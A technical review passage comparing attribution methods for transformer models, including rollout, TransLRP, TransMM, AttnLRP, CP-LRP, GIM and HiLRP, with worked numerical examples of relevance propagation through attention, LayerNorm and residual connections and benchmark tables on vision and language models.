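Chefer and colleagues tested TransLRP on ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They masked 10% to 90% of the pixels, starting with the most relevant in one test and the least relevant in the other, and measured the area under the model's accuracy curve. They later added TransMM to the same comparison. Among the baselines, Grad-CAM weights the features of a late layer by the class gradient, and partial LRP uses LRP only to weight the heads of the last attention layer.

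| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| LRP through all layers | 41.94 | 43.49 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| TransLRP | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| TransMM | 17.32 | 54.61 |

TransLRP improves on rollout by three points on one area and one point on the other. In an ablation, replacing the gradients with attention weights gave areas of 18.23 and 52.88. Using only the attention layer closest to the output, which removes the multiplication across layers, gave 18.01 and 52.43. The gradients and the multiplication therefore each contribute between one and two points. Using only a layer near the input gave poor results, 27.33 and 37.42.

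Explaining the correct class instead of the predicted one shows the gradient's effect more directly. The switch changes the map only for images the model gets wrong. TransLRP's area for the most relevant pixels then fell from 17.03 to 16.04. The area for LRP through all layers went from 41.94 to 41.93, so its maps hardly depended on the class.

TransLRP also did best at outlining objects in 4,276 images with known outlines. Its average overlap with the correct regions was 62%, against 58% for partial LRP and 55% for rollout. On film reviews, it agreed best with the passages that people marked as reasons for the verdict. Both results concern how sensible the maps look to people, but a faithful map may have to leave the object out, as the husky classifier showed.

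TransMM and TransLRP differ by less than half a point in both columns of the table, and each is better in one. Chefer and colleagues found similar results on VisualBERT, which answers questions about images using self-attention over words and image regions together. On 10,000 questions, removing the most relevant words gave an area of 31.66 with TransMM and 33.91 with TransLRP, and removing the most relevant image regions gave 49.90 and 49.39. They concluded that the LRP pass is unnecessary. The results support this for the LRP rules in TransLRP, but the experiments did not include LRP methods that use other rules for attention.

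### Models that attend from one input to another

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same tokens. Some models also use cross-attention, where the queries come from one set of tokens and the keys and values from another. In LXMERT, for instance, the words of a question attend to regions of an image, and the regions attend to the words. A single running matrix is no longer enough, so TransMM keeps four. R_tt records how text tokens depend on text, R_ti how text tokens depend on the image, R_ii how image tokens depend on the image, and R_it how image tokens depend on text. At the start, R_tt and R_ii are identities and the other two are zero.

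When text tokens attend to each other, they pass on both the text and any image content they have already absorbed. TransMM therefore updates both matrices in the text rows:

R_tt ← R_tt + M·R_tt
R_ti ← R_ti + M·R_ti

When text tokens attend to the image, the updates are

R_ti ← R_ti + (R̄_tt)ᵀ·M·R̄_ii
R_tt ← R_tt + M·R_it

The second line accounts for text information that image tokens may already contain. The bars mark a normalisation in which TransMM subtracts the identity, scales each row of the remainder to sum to one, and adds the identity back. In the two-patch example, the CLS row [1, 0.2, 0.1] would become [1, 0.67, 0.33]. Gradients tend to make the entries of M small, so without this step the identity would outweigh attention's contribution.

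Counting routes as in rollout would give M·R_ii for the first line, without the extra factor on the left. Chefer and colleagues include that factor to account for earlier mixing among the text tokens. They report that ablations favour both the factor and the normalisation, but the factor is a heuristic and doesn't follow from how the network computes.

LXMERT's CLS token belongs to the text, so its row in R_tt gives the relevance of the words and its row in R_ti gives the relevance of the image regions. Removing the most relevant image regions on 10,000 questions gave an area of 51.1 for TransMM, 52.75 for TransLRP and 57.23 for rollout. These areas are high because the model can still predict many answers from the question alone. For the words, where self-attention dominates the calculation, TransMM and TransLRP were almost equal at 21.61 and 21.68.

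The gap was wider on DETR, an object detector whose decoder has one query token for each possible object. Row j of the matrix from decoder to image scores the image regions for detection j. Chefer and colleagues turned these scores into object outlines on 5,000 images and measured their average precision. They counted an outline as correct at 20% overlap instead of the usual 50%, and left out small objects. TransMM reached 13.1, TransLRP 7.2 and rollout 0.1. TransLRP had no rule for cross-attention, so its score uses only the last cross-attention matrix. The result shows that tracking all the layers helps, but this is again a test of locating objects.

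### Refinements from 2026

*FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) keeps the product of attention and gradient but changes how it combines heads and layers. It weights each head by its share of the total absolute gradient in its layer. It then skips the early layers and adds the rest instead of multiplying them. The first layer included is the one that gives the best insertion or deletion score on validation images.

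In the two-patch example, adding the CLS rows of M₁ and M₂ gives 0.6 and 0.3 instead of 0.66 and 0.44. The sum keeps the single steps but loses the routes that pass through another patch. It also avoids the scaling problem, because multiplying the logits by four multiplies both scores by four. Skipping early layers is consistent with the poor result near the input in TransLRP's ablation. But in Abnar and Zuidema's small text model, the first layer's weights were the most informative, so the best starting layer may depend on the model.

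FocusViT had the highest Faithfulness Correlation on all five image datasets in the comparison. It scored 0.050 on photographs of indoor scenes, against 0.046 for rollout, and 0.064 on pets, against 0.024. The largest gain was on Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects, where it scored 0.156 against 0.015. Apart from that result, all the correlations are close to zero, so even the best maps predicted little of the change in output. The comparison does not separate the effects of the three changes. Producing one explanation takes about 12% longer than with rollout. The published formula uses the gradient of a loss. A classification loss falls as the class becomes more likely, so keeping its positive gradients would keep the evidence against the class. Anyone who implements the method should therefore check the sign of the gradient.

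*Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2026) adds class information to rollout through a separate Grad-CAM map. The method rescales the patch scores to run from 0 to 1 and collects them in a vector d, with the CLS token's entry fixed at 1. At every layer, it multiplies entry (i, j) of A + I by d_i·d_j and then scales each row to sum to one. The scaling cancels d_i, which is the same throughout row i, and leaves d_j, which gates the source token.

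Suppose the CLS row of A is [0.2, 0.5, 0.3] and d is [1, 0.2, 1]. Adding the identity gives [1.2, 0.5, 0.3], multiplying by the gate gives [1.2, 0.1, 0.3], and scaling gives about [0.75, 0.06, 0.19]. Ordinary rollout gives [0.6, 0.25, 0.15], so the gate reverses the ranking of the two patches. The patch with the lowest Grad-CAM score has a gate of zero, so it cannot contribute, however much attention it receives.

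The gate's effect depends on model size. On 800 ImageNet images, the smallest vision transformer had a worse deletion score with the gate (0.200) than with plain rollout (0.187), since lower is better. On ViT-Base, the gate improved deletion from 0.397 to 0.249 and insertion from 0.654 to 0.755. On ViT-Large, it improved deletion from 0.564 to 0.398. TransLRP's deletion score was better than rollout's on ViT-Base (0.309) but worse on ViT-Large (0.609), so its advantage in the original tests does not carry over to every model.

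Most of the improvement over rollout comes from the Grad-CAM map. Grad-CAM alone scored 0.248 for deletion and 0.748 for insertion on ViT-Base, practically the same as the full method. Jo and colleagues also multiplied an ordinary rollout map by the gate d once at the end. Given only the top 10% of patches from each map, the model retained 63.3% of its original confidence with the gate applied in every layer, 62.9% with it applied once, and 27.3% without it. The layer-by-layer version has a larger advantage in agreement between its intermediate and final maps, but that measures the method's consistency with itself.

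*PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) replaces the matrix product with PageRank, the algorithm Google originally used to rank web pages. It builds a graph with one node for each token at each level of the network, so six tokens and six layers give 42 nodes. Edges run in both directions between neighbouring levels, with weights taken from the entries of M. At each step, a random walker follows an edge with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps to a node drawn from a fixed distribution. The tokens' scores come from how often the walker visits the nodes, so the method doesn't read them from a CLS row.

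The table compares methods by AOPC (higher is better) on BERT classifiers for five text datasets, with 10% to 90% of the tokens masked. It includes a version of PR-XAI that uses only attention weights.

| Dataset | Rollout | PR-XAI, attention only | TransLRP | PR-XAI, attention times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 0.322 | 0.372 | 0.399 | 0.412 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 0.354 | 0.361 | 0.355 | 0.380 |
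| Yelp | 0.260 | 0.394 | 0.411 | 0.437 |
| Amazon | 0.304 | 0.387 | 0.375 | 0.443 |
| AG News | 0.249 | 0.381 | 0.377 | 0.402 |

Rollout and the attention-only version of PageRank start from the same weights, so the difference between their scores reflects how they combine layers. PageRank did better on every dataset, by between 0.007 (IMDB) and 0.134 (Yelp). Adding gradients improved its score by another 0.02 to 0.06. This full version beat all 13 baselines on four datasets, while partial LRP led on Yelp with 0.443. The baselines did not include TransMM, which uses the same matrices M, so it remains open whether PageRank also beats the matrix product when both use gradients.

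Azarkhalili and colleagues also tested long texts by surrounding film reviews with neutral sentences that should not affect the verdict. They measured what share of the top 10% of tokens still came from the review. With 100 to 200 tokens in each added passage, the share was 71% for PR-XAI, 68% for the attention-based method AttCAT and 61% for raw attention.

### Decoders and vision-language models

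Most of these tests use encoders, where every token can attend to every other. Current language models are decoders, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. They have no CLS token, so the scores come from the row of the position that predicts the next word. For a longer answer, one can repeat the calculation for each word or take a gradient that covers several words.

Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout favours early tokens in models where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose three tokens each spread their attention evenly over the tokens they can attend to. In one layer, the third token attends equally to the first and the second. After two layers of rollout, the third token's row, which gives each token's share of importance, is about [0.32, 0.24, 0.44]. The first token's share is larger than the second's because the second token also attends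 to the first, while the first attends only to itself. More layers widen the gap, although no attention weight singles out the first token. Abnar and Zuidema suggest correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to. For PR-XAI, Azarkhalili and colleagues expect the opposite bias, with importance accumulating on late tokens, and they restrict the method to encoders.

In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) adapted TransMM to models that take an image and a question and generate an answer. They use the gradient of a loss on selected words of the answer, so the same question of sign arises as with FocusViT. They apply the ReLU to the gradient before multiplying by A, which gives the same result as applying it afterwards because attention weights are never negative. After adding the identity, they scale each row to sum to one, so the scores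 cannot grow from layer to layer as they do in TransMM.

Sengupta and colleagues used the maps to study how the models Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL count simple shapes in artificial images. On textured backgrounds, when the question named the objects' colour or shape, the maps shifted towards the objects and the counts improved. When the objects themselves had textures, more detailed questions also increased the overlap between map and objects, but the counting errors tended to grow. The wording affected the maps in much the same way for images with fewer than 10 objects and for images with more than 30. Yet on textured backgrounds, the smaller Qwen model's average error rose from 14% of the true count for fewer than 10 objects to 41% for 30 to 39 objects. The study compared the maps with the objects' positions but did not remove the highlighted patches, so the mismatch between maps and counts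 could come from the maps or from how the models use what they attend to.

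## Propagating relevance through an attention head

The LRP pass in TransLRP is only one way of sending relevance through attention, and researchers have proposed several others. All of them have to deal with the step that combines the value vectors:

y_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

The basic rule suits neurons that multiply their inputs by fixed weights. In an attention head, the weights A_ij also depend on the input, and the rule does not determine how to divide the relevance of the product A_ij v_j between its two factors. The softmax also makes the weights depend on one another, so raising one source token's attention logit (its scaled query-key score) lowers the weights of all the others.

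Suppose one receiving token attends to two source tokens, with attention logits of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are 3 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Each value vector has a single component, 2 for the first token and 4 for the second. The output is 0.75·2 + 0.25·4 = 2.5, and its relevance is also 2.5.

Gradient times input assigns relevance of 1.5 and 1.0 to the two values, which already add up to the output of 2.5. It also assigns relevance to the logits. Raising the first logit moves attention from the value 4 to the value 2, which lowers the output and gives a gradient of −0.375. Multiplying this gradient by the logit gives −0.41. The second logit is zero, so its relevance is also zero. The first logit is the product of a query and a key, and each has a relevance of −0.41, so the total falls to 1.68.

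Ali and colleagues showed that, for a head with centred inputs, this error is twice the covariance between the attention logits and the content of the source tokens, with the attention weights as probabilities. In the example, the covariance is negative because the token with more attention has the smaller value. The covariance will rarely be exactly zero in a trained model, since the same tokens determine both the logits and the content.

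### An early rule from machine translation

In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) asked how much a translation model relies on the source sentence and how much on the words it has already produced. Conservation matters here because the two shares have to add up to 100%.

Voita and colleagues approximated the softmax with a Taylor expansion, which estimates a function as its value at a reference point plus its slope there times the distance from that point. At their reference point, all attention logits are zero, so each of n source tokens has a weight of 1/n. They divided this constant equally among the logits and added to each share the logit's value times the slope. They then passed relevance down in proportion to the positive contributions.

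In an English-to-French model, the method showed that the original sentence lost influence as the translation grew longer. Replacing the beginning of the translation with random text sharply reduced the original's influence, even when the random text was a single token. The researchers connect this to hallucination, in which a model writes a fluent translation that has little to do with the original.

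The method's weakness is that it divides the constant equally. In the small head, the second logit is zero, yet it gets half of the constant 0.5 for each weight, so it receives relevance. The next step must divide that relevance among the components of the query and the key, in proportion to their shares of the logit. Under the basic rule, this means dividing by zero or by a tiny ε. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) showed how relevance then explodes. On a question about Mount Everest, equal division produced scores as large as 10^15, while the two current methods stayed between −4 and 4. TransLRP, which passes relevance through the softmax unchanged, failed in the same way.

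This argument assumes the basic rule in the step below the softmax. Voita and colleagues used the z⁺ rule there, whose denominator contains only positive contributions and so vanishes less easily. But Achtibat and colleagues also found numerical instabilities in preliminary tests of the Voita and Chefer variants and left both out of their benchmark.

### Holding the attention weights constant

CP-LRP, the method of Ali and colleagues, treats the attention weights as fixed numbers for the input at hand. The head then becomes a linear layer, and the basic rule applies to each component of the value vectors:

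R(v_j) = Σ_i (A_ij v_j / Σ_k A_ik v_k) R(y_i)

In the small head, the first source token receives 1.5 and the second receives 1.0. The total is 2.5, so the step conserves relevance.

The method is easy to program. It stops gradients at the attention weights and at the scaling factor in LayerNorm, then computes gradient times input. This takes no longer than ordinary gradient times input and is usually faster. A 2026 method called DAVE also holds the attention weights constant, according to *Playing the Network Backward*.

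The drawback of CP-LRP is that queries and keys receive no relevance. Suppose a model answers a question about a passage. The question's words help determine, through the queries, which part of the passage gets attention. CP-LRP assigns relevance to the passage for its content but none to the question for directing attention there. The question's words can receive relevance only when their own value vectors enter a sum or through the residual connections.

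### Dividing relevance between weights and values

AttnLRP sends relevance to both factors of the product. Achtibat and colleagues derive an equal split from Shapley values, an idea from game theory that averages what each participant adds over all possible orders of joining. If absent factors count as zero, a product stays at zero until its last factor joins. Each of two factors comes last in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. For component p of the value vectors, the attention weight A_ij receives

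R(A_ij) = Σ_p A_ij v_jp R(y_ip) / (2 y_ip)

The value v_jp receives the same terms, summed over the receiving tokens i instead of over p. In the small head, the weights receive relevance of 0.75 and 0.5, and the values receive the same amounts.

The relevance of the weights must then pass through the softmax. Consider one row of the attention matrix, with logits z_j and weights A_j. When z_j rises, its own weight changes at the rate A_j(1 − A_j), and every other weight A_k changes at the rate −A_k A_j. The contribution of z_j to a weight is z_j times the corresponding rate. Dividing each contribution by the weight, multiplying by that weight's relevance and adding up gives

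R(z_j) = z_j (R(A_j) − A_j Σ_k R(A_k))

The term in brackets compares the relevance that a weight received with its proportional share of the total. In the small head, the first weight received 0.75 out of 1.25. Its proportional share is 0.75·1.25 = 0.94, so the term in brackets is −0.19, and multiplying it by the logit of 1.10 gives −0.21. The second logit gets 0. AttnLRP then splits each logit's relevance equally between query and key.

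The negative sign makes sense because the logits lower the head's output. If both logits were zero, the head would average the two values and produce 3. The actual logits give more weight to the smaller value, so the output is 2.5. AttnLRP gets the direction of this effect right, although −0.21 is less than half of the actual change. CP-LRP leaves the effect out.

Only 1.04 of the original 2.5 reaches the values and logits (0.75 + 0.5 − 0.21). The remaining 1.46 goes to a constant term, as with a bias. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that the softmax produces weights of 1/n even when every logit is zero. They argue that part of each weight therefore comes from no particular token, and that assigning this part to a constant preserves the relevance.

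Adding 1 to both logits leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged, but it changes how AttnLRP divides relevance between the logits:

| Method | Value 1 | Value 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Constant term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.21 | 0 | 1.46 |
| AttnLRP, both logits raised by 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.39 | 0.19 | 1.46 |

The logits' total stays at −0.21 because the brackets in the softmax rule always sum to zero. Such a shift can arise from a bias that the model adds to every key. If the rule for the layer that produces the keys assigns this bias its own share of the relevance, as in AttnLRP, the source tokens' scores return to their earlier values one step further down. A rule that gives the bias's share to the tokens would carry the change into the final attribution.

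Both methods split the relevance sent through the values in the ratio 3 to 2, but AttnLRP's shares are half as large. In a model with residual connections, the halving applies only to the attention branch, so a route through the values of two attention layers keeps a quarter of what CP-LRP would give it. The rest either reaches tokens through queries and keys or stays with the constant term. AttnLRP therefore gives relatively more relevance to routes with fewer attention steps than CP-LRP does, even where the softmax part contributes nothing.

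### Removal and question-answering tests

Achtibat and colleagues removed inputs from most to least relevant and then in the reverse order. They scored each method by the area between the two output curves, where a larger area is better. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, they instead checked how often the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer.

| Method | ViT-B, ImageNet (area) | Llama 2, film reviews (area) | Llama 2, Wikipedia (area) | Mixtral, SQuAD (accuracy) | Flan-T5, SQuAD (accuracy) |
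|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| TransMM | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP with γ rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP has the highest score in every column, tied with TransMM in the last. But on the vision transformer, it also uses the γ rule in the linear layers. Adding that rule to CP-LRP raises its score from 2.53 to 6.06, and then replacing CP-LRP's treatment of attention with AttnLRP's adds only another 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters.

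The gains on language models are larger, but the methods compared there differ in more than their treatment of attention. AttnLRP also halves relevance at products inside the feed-forward networks of Llama and Mixtral. Achtibat and colleagues link the jump from 0.50 to 0.96 on Mixtral to these products and to Mixtral's expert layers, where a softmax chooses among several feed-forward networks. The gain is 0.03 on Flan-T5, which they describe as having only standard attention layers. The results support AttnLRP as a complete set of rules for these language models, but they are weaker evidence for its treatment of the attention head. The SQuAD test also assumes that the model relied on the marked answer, so it partly measures how sensible an attribution looks.

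In the Mount Everest example, the model was about to write a digit of the height that climbers reached in 1922. AttnLRP gave the highest score to that digit in the article, while CP-LRP put much of its relevance on the start-of-text marker and highlighted more unrelated words.

AttnLRP also yields scores for neurons inside the network, including those in queries and keys. Achtibat and colleagues applied it to Phi-1.5, a small language model that completed a sentence about where the ice bear lives with "Arctic". They used the scores to find a neuron that responds to texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This confirms that the neurons affect the output. However, both belong to feed-forward networks, where CP-LRP also assigns relevance, so the demonstration does not depend on the softmax rule.

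### Equal functions with unequal attributions

An attribution method satisfies implementation invariance if it gives the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, even by different steps. You et al. proved that AttnLRP's product rule violates this condition. Their example is again the product x₁·x₂·x₃ = 2·3·4 = 24. If a network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, the rule gives half the relevance to x₃ and splits the other half between x₁ and x₂, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Splitting the relevance among all three factors at once would give each a score of 8.

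You and colleagues then tested the rule on handwritten-digit classifiers that used attention without a softmax. In such a model, the output is the same whether the keys are multiplied first by the queries or by the values. They built one network for each order, with the same weights and an accuracy of about 85%. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, while those of integrated gradients agreed perfectly. This invariance did not bring integrated gradients close to leave-one-out, which measures the effects of removing pixels. Their correlation was −0.37, while AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 in one network and −0.07 in the other.

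A defender of AttnLRP can reply that ordinary transformers have a softmax between the two products, so nobody can regroup them. You et al. acknowledge that this prevents a direct test on such models. LRP is also meant to follow the steps of a computation, so different steps may deserve different scores. This argument is reasonable for studying how a network works inside, but weaker for finding which words the output depends on, since that answer should be the same for both networks.

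The objection also applies to CP-LRP, because its result for the product of three inputs would depend on which factors one holds constant. The choice seems natural in a standard attention head because the softmax separates weights from values, but it is still a choice about how to describe the computation.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

You et al. also compared both methods with leave-one-out on BERT models that classify short film reviews (SST) and long ones (IMDB). The table shows the average correlation with leave-one-out scores and the gap between two removal tests, one starting with the least relevant tokens and the other with the most relevant. A larger gap is better.

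| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on short reviews, but the difference practically disappears on long ones. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more correlated words, which would make removing them one at a time less informative.

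The removal gaps do not show which method is better, since each method leads on one dataset. On SST, removing the highest-scoring words first lowers the output further with AttnLRP, to an average of 0.05 against 0.22 for CP-LRP, but removing the lowest-scoring words first preserves the output better with CP-LRP, at 1.00 against 0.88. The difference of 0.04 between their gaps is small compared with how much the measure fluctuates. Using CP-LRP's rule in layers 2 to 12 and AttnLRP's in layer 1 gives a gap of 0.98, but using CP-LRP's rule in every layer gives 0.79.

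This layer-by-layer replacement shows that the benefit of skipping the softmax depends on the texts as well as the layer. On SST, skipping it in the last six layers raises the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 from skipping it in every layer. Skipping it in the first six raises the correlation only to 0.29. On IMDB, skipping it in the first seven layers gives 0.30, while skipping it in the last two lowers the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

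You et al. propose two reasons why the softmax rule might go wrong. The first is that equal logits produce equal weights by default, so LRP spreads relevance evenly over tokens that had no effect. This describes the rule of Voita et al. better than AttnLRP's, which gives a zero logit zero relevance and gives equal logits amounts that cancel out. The second reason is more convincing because AttnLRP uses the slope of the softmax at the current logits, and that slope may poorly predict the effect of a change as large as removing a token.

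The small head illustrates this problem. Masking the first source token gives the second all the attention and raises the output from 2.5 to 4, so the first token's leave-one-out score is −1.5. Masking the second token lowers the output to 2, for a score of 0.5. Yet both LRP methods rank the first token above the second. CP-LRP gives 1.5 and 1.0, and AttnLRP gives 0.65 and 0.5 after adding each key's share to its value's. Setting a token's value to zero while keeping the original attention weights lowers the output by 1.5 for the first token and 1.0 for the second, which equals the CP-LRP scores. But You et al. masked tokens and let the model recompute its attention, so the arithmetic of a single head does not explain CP-LRP's better agreement on SST.

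One could also defend AttnLRP by questioning leave-one-out as the reference. On IMDB, ranking tokens by their leave-one-out scores gives a removal gap of 3.14, less than half of what either LRP method achieves. Part of this shortfall may come from the test, which removed blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out removed single tokens. But a shortfall would also be expected if long reviews repeat their evidence, so that no single word matters much.

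### How much relevance reaches the input

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani et al., 2026) extends LRP to vision transformers that restrict attention to small windows or merge neighbouring patches between layers. It sorts the operations in these models into four types: linear maps, products of two input-dependent quantities, normalisations and gates (including the softmax), and operations that only rearrange entries. Each type has a rule that conserves relevance, apart from the effects of biases and stabilisers, so any chain of these operations does too.

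For attention, they chose CP-LRP's rule over the other existing treatment, AttnLRP's softmax rule, because they want the scores to represent shares of the class logit. In their comparison, CP-LRP's rule retained 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 for the softmax rule. On the standard vision transformer ViT-B, the softmax rule located objects better, but its conservation error was more than twice as large.

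AttnLRP's ranking can still be right despite this loss. The loss matters more when comparing the shares of two groups of tokens, as Voita and colleagues did. If 71% of the relevance goes elsewhere, the remaining scores can still be ranked, but they no longer show how much of the output each group accounts for.

The advantage in locating objects is not consistent either. Nishankar and colleagues measured how often the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object. On ViT-B, AttnLRP scored 0.78 and HiLRP 0.70. On DeiT-B, another transformer with ordinary attention, AttnLRP scored 0.84 and HiLRP 0.90. The two methods also differ in their rules outside attention, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of how they treat the softmax.

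The same check can also miss a complete failure of conservation. When Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to PVT, a model that merges patches, normalisation layers without a suitable rule reduced the total relevance to zero, but the highest-scoring pixel still lay on the object in 80% of images. HiLRP itself conserves relevance only approximately at the pixel level, where its totals ranged from 0.13 to 0.77 of the class logit across five models.

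Nishankar and colleagues also reject Faithfulness Correlation for these models. For every combination of model and method, its average lay between −0.07 and 0.09, while the scores of single images typically varied by 0.23. They conclude that the measure cannot distinguish between methods. This holds for single images, but averaging over 100 images, as in their main benchmark, would reduce the standard error to about 0.02, so some differences between averages could be real. They prefer agreement with sampled Shapley values, but they did not include AttnLRP in their comparison on that measure.

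### When attended tokens carry the same information

Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, also find fault with the gradient through the softmax, but they strengthen this path instead of cutting it. Suppose three source tokens have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing only the first token's logit moves its attention to the second token, and the output stays at 1. The same happens if only the second is suppressed, with its attention moving to the first. Suppressing both moves attention to the third token, and the output falls to 0. Edin and colleagues use the term self-repair for the way the softmax makes up for the loss of either token alone.

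The gradient misses the importance of these logits too. Let g_j be the rate at which the model's output f rises with the weight A_j. The gradient for a logit is then

∂f/∂z_j = A_j (g_j − Σ_k A_k g_k)

If all tokens with substantial weight have the same g, the weighted average of g is close to that shared value, so the bracket is close to zero. The bracket in AttnLRP's softmax rule vanishes under the same condition, so the queries and keys behind these logits receive almost no relevance.

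GIM (gradient interaction modifications) changes only the backward pass. When it computes the softmax gradient, it divides the logits by a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more even. With logits of 4, 4 and 0, for example, the third weight rises from 0.009 to 0.063. The bracket for the first token equals this third weight, so it also grows sevenfold. GIM also halves relevance at products, as AttnLRP does, and treats the scaling in normalisation layers as constant.

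Edin and colleagues tested whether self-repair occurs in practice by suppressing the two largest logits in attention rows of Llama 3.2 1B, separately and together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. They measured the change within the attention head instead of rerunning the whole model, so that other parts of the network could not compensate.

They defend the stronger signal with the example of a firing squad. If two soldiers fire at the same moment and either shot would kill, both are responsible, although removing one shot would not save the prisoner. The example also counts against using leave-one-out as the reference for LRP, since leave-one-out would give both soldiers a score of zero. However, it does not show that relevance has to pass through the softmax, because CP-LRP already gives the two redundant tokens 0.5 each through their values.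 The softmax path adds credit for the queries and keys that directed attention to them.

Edin and colleagues compared the methods on seven language models and six datasets. They replaced tokens with a space, starting with the most relevant, and measured the average drop in the output as a fraction of its original value. These are the results for FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to verify, on the five models for which they report AttnLRP. A larger drop is better.

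| Model | Gradient times input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

AttnLRP beats CP-LRP on all five models, and on two of them CP-LRP does worse than plain gradient times input. This supports the results of Achtibat and colleagues, with newer models and from a different research group. The comparison has the same limitation as theirs, because AttnLRP and GIM halve relevance in the feed-forward networks and CP-LRP does not. When Edin and colleagues added their changes to gradient times input one by one, halving and constant normalisation helped far more together than separately. A fairer comparison would include a method that combines CP-LRP's treatment of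 attention with halving in the feed-forward networks.

GIM's advantage over AttnLRP is smaller. In the table, it leads on two models, ties on two and loses on one. When the least relevant tokens are removed first, it beats AttnLRP on four of the five. Edin and colleagues caution that a higher temperature changes the gradient in several ways, so the better scores do not prove that correcting for self-repair caused the improvement. They also have no firm explanation for the loss on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whose gradients were about a hundred times larger than those of the other models.

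## Propagating relevance through the rest of the transformer block

Relevance also has to pass through LayerNorm, the residual connections and the feed-forward network. At the input layer of many models, it reaches a sum of word and position vectors.

### Layer normalisation

LayerNorm centres and rescales a vector x:

y_i = (x_i − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ali and colleagues prove that gradient times input keeps only a fraction of the relevance at this step:

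Σ R(x_i) = ε / (Var(x) + ε) · Σ R(y_i)

With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, gradient times input leaves only about one part in 100,000 of the relevance after normalization. This happens because normalization involves a division, and the method gives the numerator a positive credit and the denominator an equally large negative one. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that the two cancel exactly for a broad class of quotients.

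If x = (5, 1), the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so LayerNorm gives y = (1, −1). Suppose the model's output is f = 3y₁ + y₂ = 2. With only two components, LayerNorm always turns the larger into 1 and the smaller into −1, so a small change in x doesn't change y. Both gradients of f with respect to x are therefore zero, and neither input gets any relevance. In longer vectors, the individual relevance scores need not be zero, but they still sum to almost zero.

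Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the standard deviation as a constant. In the example it stays at 2, which makes the output a linear function, f = (x₁ − x₂)/2. The inputs then receive 2.5 and −0.5, which again total 2. The rule gives a component no relevance for its effect on the scale, even though a component far from the mean raises the standard deviation and so shrinks all the others.

The repair matters most in models such as BERT, which apply LayerNorm after the residual addition, so all relevance passes through it in every layer. Ali and colleagues used an insertion test to evaluate their two rules separately and together. On short film reviews, the area under the curve was 0.847 for gradient times input, 0.855 with the attention weights held constant, 0.907 with the LayerNorm scale held constant, and 0.908 with both. The LayerNorm rule alone beat the attention rule alone on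 all nine datasets.

### Residual connections

At a residual connection, LRP splits the relevance of each component of the sum z = x + F(x) between the two terms in proportion to their values. The module's input x receives R(z)·x/z, and its output F(x) receives the rest. Addition is linear, so gradient times input already follows this rule and conserves total relevance.

As with TransLRP's residual connections, terms of opposite sign can receive huge shares of the relevance. The harm depends on the rules used higher up. Suppose that x = 10 and F(x) = −9.9, so their sum z is 0.1. If the rules above all amount to gradient times input with a modified gradient g, then R(z) = z·g. With g = 2, the sum has a relevance of only 0.2, and the terms receive 20 and −19.8. But a rule such as z⁺ can assign a large relevance to a small sum. If it assigns 5, the terms receive 500 and −495.

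When both terms come from the same token, their shares are added back together lower in the network and largely cancel. But if F(x) carries content from another token, one token gets a strongly positive score and the other a strongly negative one, even though together they contributed very little.

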